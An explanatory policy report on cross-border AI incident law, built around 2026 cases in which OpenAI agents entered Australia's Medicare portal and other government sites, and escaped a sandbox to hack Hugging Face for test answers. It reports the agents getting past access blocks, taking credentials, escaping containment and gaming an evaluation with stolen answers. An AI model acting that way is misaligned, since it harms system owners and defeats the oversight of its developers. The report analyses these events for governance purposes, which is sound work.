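# Cross-border AI incidents: who must disclose, investigate and fix them

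## What makes an AI incident cross-border, and who is involved

A cross-border AI incident is an event in which an AI system from one country causes harm in another. Those harmed may include a hospital patient, a person whose face appears in a faked image, or the owner of a computer network. Someone must then report the event, someone must investigate it, and someone must make the developer change the model. A single government can usually handle all of this within one country, but in a cross-border incident the people harmed and the people who hold the records live under different governments.

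This is the usual situation for most countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer at the technical frontier. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. If one of these models causes harm in Chile or Kenya, the ministry responding will almost always be dealing with a foreign company. Australia was in that position in 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered the government's Medicare statistics portal.

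### What counts as an AI incident

The usual starting point is a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system, or several together, causes harm. The harm may stem from a system's "development, use or malfunction", the link may be direct or indirect, and the harm must be of at least one of these kinds:

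- injury to people or harm to their health;
- "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure";
- "violations of human rights", or a breach of laws that protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights";
- "harm to property, communities or the environment".

The categories are wider than they look. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

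An AI incident involves harm, so a software bug alone doesn't count as one. If a chatbot garbles dates, there is no incident until someone is harmed, for example because a pharmacy relies on the dates and a patient takes an expired drug. Many incidents involve no bug at all. Perset and Aranda count misuse, intentional or not, as a form of "use", so fraud committed with a cloned voice is an AI incident even if the cloning software worked correctly.

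A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses as "AI hazards", a separate term for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts them as incidents, as does the AI Incident Database, a public archive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and finds that most policy documents count an event as an incident only if harm has already happened. It leaves open whether anyone should standardise the wording.

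The disagreement matters for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server, looks around and leaves. Under the OECD's wording, the break-in probably becomes an incident once the owner has to pay specialists to check the server, because financial loss counts as harm to property. It is also an incident if the agent copied personal data in breach of privacy law. If neither applies, it is a hazard. Laws that require companies to report incidents have their own triggers, most of them narrower.

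The word "development" in the definition also matters more now than it did in 2024. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen events in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A model can cause an incident abroad while its developer is still testing it, before any product is on the market.

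The OECD's definition doesn't mention countries, so whether an incident is cross-border has to be established separately. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One optional field is for the country where the incident occurred, and another is for the organisation that developed or deployed the system. There is no field for the developer's country. A person could fill in every mandatory field without revealing that the incident crossed a border.

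Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether the same model failing in the same way in thirty countries is one incident or thirty. This matters because thirty small national incidents may each look too minor to pursue. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for moving an incident from national handling to international coordination, and proposed some in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

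### The companies and countries in the chain

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company in California trains a language model. A software firm in Dublin builds the model into a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and sells the tool under its own name. A hospital in Lisbon uses the tool, which ranks a man having a heart attack as a minor case.

The Californian company trained the model, so it is the developer. The Dublin firm is the provider of the tool, because EU law uses "provider" for whoever places an AI system or model on the market under its own name. The Californian company may also be the provider of the model, so readers of EU documents have to check which product a passage concerns. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service. A cloud host owns the servers that run the model, and may hold technical records that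 neither the hospital nor the Dublin firm has seen. The victim is the patient, who has dealt only with the hospital.

The United States is the developer's country, where the company has its legal seat and keeps its staff and records. Portugal is the affected country, where the harm or intrusion happens. An incident can have dozens of affected countries. Ireland is neither the developer's country nor an affected country, but its authorities have power over the provider and may in practice influence the outcome more than officials in Washington.

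One company often fills several of these roles. When a person in Lisbon uses a developer's own chatbot, the developer is also the provider, and there is no intermediary, such as a hospital or software firm, to ask for records.

### Four patterns

Cross-border incidents differ mainly in where the model runs, who holds the evidence and where the harm lands.

| Pattern | Where the model is | Where the evidence is | Where the harm is |
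|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot used abroad | On servers of the developer or its cloud host, often outside the affected country | Requests and outputs with the developer; screenshots with users | Wherever the user or the victim lives |
| Foreign model inside a local company's product | Usually with the foreign developer or a cloud host; the product around it is local | Split: product logs with the local provider and deployer, model records abroad | Among the local company's customers |
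| Open-weight model run locally | On a local machine | On that machine, if its operator keeps logs; training records abroad | Local, or wherever the operator aims it |
| Agent acting on a stranger's system | With the developer or the customer who runs the agent | Split: the agent's logs with whoever runs it, access logs with the system's owner | On a system whose owner is not a customer |

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and a change made there alters the service for every user at once. The chatbot Grok, from the American company xAI, is one example. In December 2025 it began to generate thousands of sexualised images of people who had not consented, as Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes. The people in such images may not have accounts with the chatbot, and the picture may be their only evidence, while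 the request that produced it is in the developer's logs.

When a local product uses a foreign model, at least some of the evidence is held locally. Under the EU's AI Act, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control and tell the provider of a serious incident before they tell the authorities. In the Lisbon example, the hospital's logs would show what the tool received and how it ranked the patient, but not why. The reason may lie in the Dublin firm's tests or the Californian company's training records. Providers must currently give authorities their documented testing procedures on a reasoned request, and *The Law of Stop* recommends that deployers get access to them too.

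The law also applies more readily to the local end of this chain. Most of the duties that Schwab and colleagues mapped fall on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that regulators already supervised for other reasons. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. A hospital can therefore have to answer to a regulator for a fault that only an overseas company could have found.

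An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. The developer cannot see how people use their copies. An operator who uses the model for fraud is unlikely to keep careful logs, so the affected country may have full legal power over the machine running it but find little evidence there. Even when the machine is in the affected country, the cause of the harm can lie abroad. To take an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer settled before release. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

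In incidents involving AI agents, the victim may have no link to the AI company. In May 2026 OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI did not disclose either event until outside researchers had uncovered it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI system escaped its testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The owner of a site like the German wiki has access logs that record unusual visits, but only the company that ran the agent has a record of which model made those visits and what task it was pursuing. The owner may not know that an AI was involved, and has no contract under which to ask for the company's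 record.

Sidhu and colleagues argue more broadly that signs of an incident are scattered among cloud hosts, developers and the companies that build on the developers' models, and that none of them can see all the signs. In a cross-border incident, the signs are also split between countries.

### Making law, judging and enforcing

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people and events. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in an American Society of International Law handbook, divides it into the power to make law for a person or conduct, the power to bring a party before a court, and the power to compel obedience or punish refusal. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) counts only two kinds, because it treats judging as partly making rules and partly applying them. Keeping courts separate is more useful for AI incidents,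 because a victim can win a judgment and still collect nothing.

Of a state's legal powers, the power to make laws reaches furthest beyond its borders. The standard example is the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which binds companies far outside Europe when they process the personal data of people in the EU. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, an international court held that international law contained no general ban on applying national law to acts abroad. Practice has since tightened, as van Benthem and colleagues explain, and a state now needs some link to the conduct it wants to regulate. Harm on its own soil or a threat to its vital interests can provide that link. China's Cybersecurity Law, for instance, makes overseas organisations liable if they intrude into the country's critical information infrastructure with serious consequences. A country affected by an AI incident will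 therefore usually have a legal basis for a rule that covers a foreign developer.

A court's power to judge reaches less far but still crosses borders. In November 2000 a French court gave Yahoo!, an American company, three months to block French users' access to Nazi material, although American free speech law allowed Yahoo! to publish it. Caslon Analytics, an Australian reference site, points out the difficulty that French law does not apply in the United States.

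A state can normally enforce its laws only within its own territory. American authorities may not seize property in another country to satisfy an American judgment, even if the American court had jurisdiction over the case. Police may investigate or make arrests in another country only with its consent. The *Lotus* court was much stricter about enforcement than about law-making. It said that without a rule permitting it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form" in another state's territory.

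That is why enforcement causes most of the trouble in AI incidents. An investigator needs the agent's logs, the internal test results and the engineers who can interpret them, and these are usually in the developer's country, where the authorities can demand them. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes how, after the Hugging Face break-in, fifteen American state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August 2026 to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents, on 20 August, and California's followed on 30 September. A regulator in Canberra or Berlin could send the same letter, but if the company declined, the regulator would have nobody to send to its offices.

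Countries affected by a foreign AI system can have some power over its developer, although the response to Grok is often cited as proof that they are helpless. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists Indonesia's ban on the chatbot, the demands of the British regulator Ofcom, and the California attorney general's appeal to state law, and concludes that none of them could act decisively for the others. That seems right, but the three were in different positions. Only the Californian official worked in the developer's country, and Indonesia's ban was itself enforcement within Indonesia. Schwab and colleagues go slightly too far when they describe foreign developers as companies that these states "cannot license or tax". A state can block a service on its territory, fine a local subsidiary or seize local assets. The effect of these measures depends on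 how much the developer has to lose there, and a ban does not help the owner of a website that a foreign agent has already entered.

Governments increasingly obtain data from abroad by ordering a company with a local office to hand it over. It is unclear whether such an order counts as enforcement on foreign soil; van Benthem and colleagues raise the question but deliberately leave it open. They also point out that the older route, a formal request to the other government, can be too slow for electronic evidence that changes quickly.

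Anyone who handles a cross-border incident, or judges how others handled it, therefore needs to know who must report it, who has access to investigate it and who can order a fix. The duty to report depends mainly on legislation, specifically which country's rules cover the event and whether they place the duty on the developer, the provider or the deployer. Access to investigate depends more on where the logs and staff are than on the wording of any statute. A fix is any change that stops the harm from recurring, such as retraining, a filter, a regional block or withdrawal of the model. Ordering one requires legal power over a company that is technically able to make the change. The developer's country normally has that power in the case of a hosted chatbot, but with an open-weight model there may be no company anywhere that can make the change.

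## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June to November 2026

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes Medicare spending figures on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June 2026 an AI agent entered non-public parts of that website while looking for a statistic. OpenAI was running the agent to train and evaluate a model it did not intend to release, so it was both the developer and the deployer. Services Australia did not know about this until OpenAI wrote to it in September.

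### From the access to the announcement

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access happened on 18 June, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). That was the date in the United States, when it was between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia. All later events in Canberra have Australian dates, so the delays below are counted from 19 June.

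Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, bases its timeline on almost 100 pages of them.

OpenAI trains its models to find and analyse public information by giving them research questions that users might ask. According to the company's description, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), this agent had to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and it had difficulty finding the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, then retrieved both public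 and non-public data from the Medicare portal. The model was experimental, and OpenAI was running it without the full safeguards of its public products.

Nobody noticed the agent's access to the Medicare portal at the time. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims, and by 12 August its security team had a written record of the Medicare access. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

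OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, at least 29 days after its security team made that record. It sent the five-paragraph message to an address for members of the public to report security weaknesses, which the agency's staff checked once a day. Staff found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived.

After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's cybersecurity team began checking whether the weakness was real. On Tuesday it confirmed the weakness with help from penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws. The same day Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency. Bot Mutiny, written before the documents came out, listed these five days as unexplained. The documents account for most of them: a day and a half unread, a weekend,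 and two days of checks.

The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the government's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the incident until 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the company had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its original message. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Albanese made it public from New York on 24 September, Australian time.

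| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the previous event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | – | 0 |
| OpenAI has an internal record | 12 August at the latest | 54 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 | 83 |
| Staff find the email | 11 September | 1 | 84 |
| Staff confirm the weakness and tell the Signals Directorate | 15 September | 4 | 88 |
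| Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 | 92 |
| Services Australia asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 3 | 95 |
| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 2 | 97 |

Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between the access and the email because it uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. With Australian dates for both, the gap is 83 days.

For up to 54 of those days, by OpenAI's account, neither OpenAI nor Australia knew about the incident. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, because a legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would not yet have begun. According to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the activity and called staff to an urgent review. A reporting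 deadline would have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and Australia did not. The government was responsible for the 14 days between the email and the announcement, so a rule aimed at developers would not have shortened them.

### What OpenAI and the government say happened

OpenAI's account changed between the email and the apology. In the email, its security team wrote that the model had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The team said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (the passwords and keys that let a person or program into a system). In the apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, the company said that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, written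 files and looked through source code. An agency that relied on the email alone would have had no reason to replace the credentials the model retrieved.

The government described the same event in harsher terms. Officials said the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server. According to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated access blocks in the process. Albanese said the model "didn't accept no for an answer" and had written data to a government database, but that there was no broader compromise of the government's network.

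Albanese said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained nothing involving people's personal details, and OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. Nobody independent has confirmed either statement. When Bot Mutiny summarised the case in early October, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs.

Some people doubted that the incident was a hack. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, examined archived versions of the portal and found that guests could query it for statistics without an account. The files that the agent wrote may have been chart images, which the portal generates whenever someone asks for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was "still unclear" whether the event would count as a hack. The Record published its analysis before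 OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials and read source code, which is much harder to explain as ordinary use of a public website. The case that this was not a hack now looks weak, though the files may still have been chart images.

OpenAI says it delayed because it wanted to give the agencies a full account and needed time to investigate, but concedes that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". That explanation fits badly with the email, which was short and, after four weeks, still wrong or at least incomplete about credentials. Albanese objected to the way OpenAI gave notice as well as the delay. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, quotes him calling the manner of notification "unacceptable" because OpenAI had used a public mailbox and had not contacted the government directly. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister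 at the time, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September.

The Medicare portal was one of several Australian systems involved. OpenAI listed three more:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained configuration details, job records and logs, but no individual crime records.
- From the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
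- From the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents took statistics that appear to have been public, and their attempts to get past access controls failed.

Information Age counted at least five federal and state websites involved by the time of the October hearing. OpenAI told the Victorian department on 10 September and the New South Wales bureau on 18 September. It did not tell the Institute until 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. OpenAI said the activity at the Institute had not met its threshold for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI probed the Institute's site in May and June. It is not yet settled whether that activity is connected to the Medicare access.

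### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review on the day of the announcement. The reviewers had to decide whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. They did not have to explain the model's behaviour. PM&C worked on the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Some of them had handled the email or waited days to hear of it, so the findings on the government's own performance come partly from agencies under examination.

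The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, published later, found that the timeliness and method of OpenAI's initial disclosure "were inadequate", but that the company had engaged constructively since then.

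The reviewers concluded that the Australian government's processes for malicious cyber activity were well designed and well tested, but were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the event was new, so they did not consider its wider policy and strategic implications early on.

The emails show how that happened. OpenAI had written about a "security vulnerability" and sent its message to a mailbox for security tips. Services Australia's head of information security then warned colleagues of "a potential vulnerability". Staff handled it as they would any vulnerability, confirming and repairing it reasonably quickly. Unusually, though, an AI system had gone into a government server without anyone telling it to, and the normal procedure for a tip-off gave nobody a reason to call the AI Safety Institute. The reviewers want the technical agencies and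 the Coordinator to share information faster. They also want agencies to plan for AI in other kinds of emergency, since they expect AI to change the likelihood and severity of many hazards.

Several of the recommendations concern the relationship with developers:

- **Recommendation 2** is for the government to keep encouraging frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, "to maximise leverage". A company with staff and equipment in Australia has something there that Australian law can reach.
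- **Recommendation 3** is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It covers misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's developer or user did not intend, as well as cyber incidents caused by agents.
- **Recommendation 4** is for the government to explore ways to encourage prompt reports, near misses included. One example is legal protection for developers and others who disclose, modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident.
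- **Recommendation 8** is for the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to criminal law, in consultation with the federal police and other agencies.

Recommendation 8 contains two options, which the government could combine. It could attach criminal penalties to "egregious regulatory non-compliance", or it could create a separate offence of failure to prevent. A company would commit that offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The attraction is that nobody would have to prove that a person meant to break in. Computer intrusion offences usually depend on intent, and OpenAI says the Medicare access was unintentional. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, compared the problem to a gun when he said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

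Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension. A company that expects protection will report early, while its facts are still rough, but one that expects prosecution will have its lawyers read every line first, because the report may become evidence of what it knew and when. The reviewers wrote that collaboration and accountability must work together, which is a fair aim. Whether they do will depend on whether the protection still holds once police become interested, and the recommendations leave that to the drafting.

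### What the government has accepted and what is law

Albanese said on 10 November that the government accepted all 18 recommendations and had begun work on them. This commits it to less than it seems to, because recommendations 3 and 8 only ask ministers and departments to "consider" or explore options, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out. The government could study mandatory reporting, decide against it, and still have carried out recommendation 3.

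The ministers' own announcements went further than the review. They plan an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach mandatory safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. The government is considering six obligations for AI companies:

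- keep security controls in place through every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- notify the Australian government rapidly of incidents;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The first of these would apply during development, and so to a model still in training, like the one in the Medicare case.

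Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reported on the day of the announcement that Australia would require AI companies to report hacks. This is not yet law, and ministers plan to introduce the bill in 2027. They have not published the form of any criminal offence or specified how many hours or days "rapidly" means. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people to test models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know they were able to do the work.

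The plan would also not settle the case that prompted it. In September the government said it would consider whether the access was a criminal offence, and in November it emerged that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The failure-to-prevent offence, as the reviewers describe it, is aimed at the company and would not by itself make those people criminally liable.

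### Who had to tell, who could inspect the evidence and who could order a change

Australia had no AI incident reporting regime that required OpenAI to tell it about the access. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes this as the general position after AI breakouts, with companies deciding how, when and what to report. OpenAI applied its own thresholds, which its apology does not explain beyond the remark about public access at the Institute. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email.

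Services Australia and OpenAI each held part of the evidence, as is usual when an agent enters someone else's system. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its portal independently, but for the agent's records it depended on OpenAI's offer to brief it. Even a government with a full legal right to those records would struggle to repeat OpenAI's search, which by October covered around 50 petabytes of data, occupied some 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than 500,000 US dollars a day. In October, a parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If the companies let them in, these experts would already be close to the logs when an incident occurred.

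Australian authorities could and did order changes to Australian systems. Services Australia repaired and hardened the portal, and by 29 September the government had told departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI itself decided to cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, so that models there work from stored copies of web pages, and to expand its monitoring. No Australian body ordered these measures or has reported testing them. Blocking the model in Australia would not have helped, because it had never been available to anyone there.

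## Deciding whether an event has to be reported

OpenAI decided for itself that the Medicare access warranted an email and that the activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not. Few governments set rules for that decision. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. To know whether it must report under any of these laws, a company has to work out whether the law covers its model and the type of event. Neither is obvious when an agent breaks into someone else's computer during testing.

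### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act uses the term serious incident. Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible;
- someone breaches an obligation in EU law that protects fundamental rights;
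- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

This definition applies to two duties. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as the patient-ranking tool in the Lisbon example. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful models, and is the one relevant to OpenAI. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on the four harms, but only for Article 73.

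The Commission's draft guidance is still the best clue to how it understands these terms. Under the draft, whether harm to property is serious depends on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* explains that a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. A provider doesn't need proof that its system caused the harm, only a reasonable likelihood. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act itself leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

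In nearly every case, a provider has to report an event only if the harm has already happened. The provider has to report it if the man in Lisbon dies because the tool ranked his heart attack as a minor case, but not if a nurse spots the mistake and moves him up the queue, which makes it a near miss. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes the fundamental rights category as a partial exception.

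Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The Code also covers cybersecurity breaches, which the four harms don't mention. Signatories have five days to report a breach, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A completed break-in can therefore be reportable even if it did no lasting damage. Most other near misses remain outside the Code, and TNW notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. Signatories must also look for incidents outside their own systems by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and third parties a way to report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

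California's term is critical safety incident, and SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

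A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, the risks the law addresses include help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone has been hurt, so only that kind could cover a near miss.

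New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Illinois also uses California's definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The three states agree on which events count but differ over deadlines and penalties.

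### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, its researchers had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computer systems, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes. They ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and exploited it to move through OpenAI's research computers to one connected to the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

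The incident involved outside companies besides Hugging Face. The agents first used a customer's exposed access point at Modal, a cloud computing company, as a staging post, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI later reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services, relaying traffic through one, storing data in another and only reading the other two.

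The agents got into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset that ran their code when one of the company's systems processed it. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), they then took over the underlying server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only from that disclosure. On 21 July it announced that the agents were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It was unclear at that stage whether the agents had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

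OpenAI later allowed METR to investigate. It also notified the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Both companies are based in the United States, but the break-in has become the main test of the reporting rules in Europe as well.

### The two cases under each test

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably not a serious incident under the AI Act, which lists four kinds of harm. Nobody died or fell ill. Even if a regulator treated the platform as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible, because Hugging Face contained the attack. Theft of personal data could breach fundamental rights, but under the Commission's draft the interference would also have to be large in scale. Hugging Face presumably spent money on the clean-up, but that expense is a poor fit for a test that depends on permanent damage. Fischer and Presta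 also conclude that the definition arguably doesn't cover the attack.

The answer changes if a cybersecurity breach counts by itself. It does under the Commission's guidelines, although Fischer and Presta point out that these are not binding. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which has a five-day reporting deadline for breaches, so the event was reportable under the Code if the rules covered the models involved. The AI Office evidently thought it had grounds to act, because it judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

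The first three kinds of incident in California's law fail quickly. The third comes closest, since OpenAI had plainly lost control of its models, but it requires a death or an injury. Arnold and Llerena take the fourth kind apart element by element:

- **Deception of the developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. They may also have simply used every available means without hiding anything, and the public record at the time didn't settle which.
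- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This is probably met. OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment, not to bring out deception or an attack on a real company.
- **Materially greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. Financial harm was limited and nobody was injured, so the event was a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

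The law's exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad. The state still said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law.

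The Medicare access falls further short of the reporting threshold on almost every test. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has reported lasting disruption to the portal. The AI Act's rights category covers only breaches of EU law, so a breach of Australian privacy law would not count. The known harm to property is the cost of checks and repairs. The Code's class for cybersecurity breaches fits better than the Act's categories, since the agent retrieved credentials and internal files from a government server.

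The Medicare case does not meet the first element of California's fourth kind of incident, which requires a model to deceive its own developer. The agent got past access blocks that belonged to Services Australia, and defeating a third party's defences does not count. It is also hard to see how a search for spending on skin medicines would show a greater risk of catastrophe.

| Test | Must harm have happened? | Do near misses count? | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
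|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, four harms | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | No | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | No, the breach is enough | Only if a breach took place | Reportable if the rules cover the models | Reportable if the rules cover the model, which is more doubtful |
| California, kinds 1 to 3 | Yes | No | Not reportable | Not reportable |
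| California, kind 4 | No | Yes, if the model deceived its developer and the risk rose | Unclear; the state said no | Not reportable |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same result, had they been in force | Same result, had they been in force |

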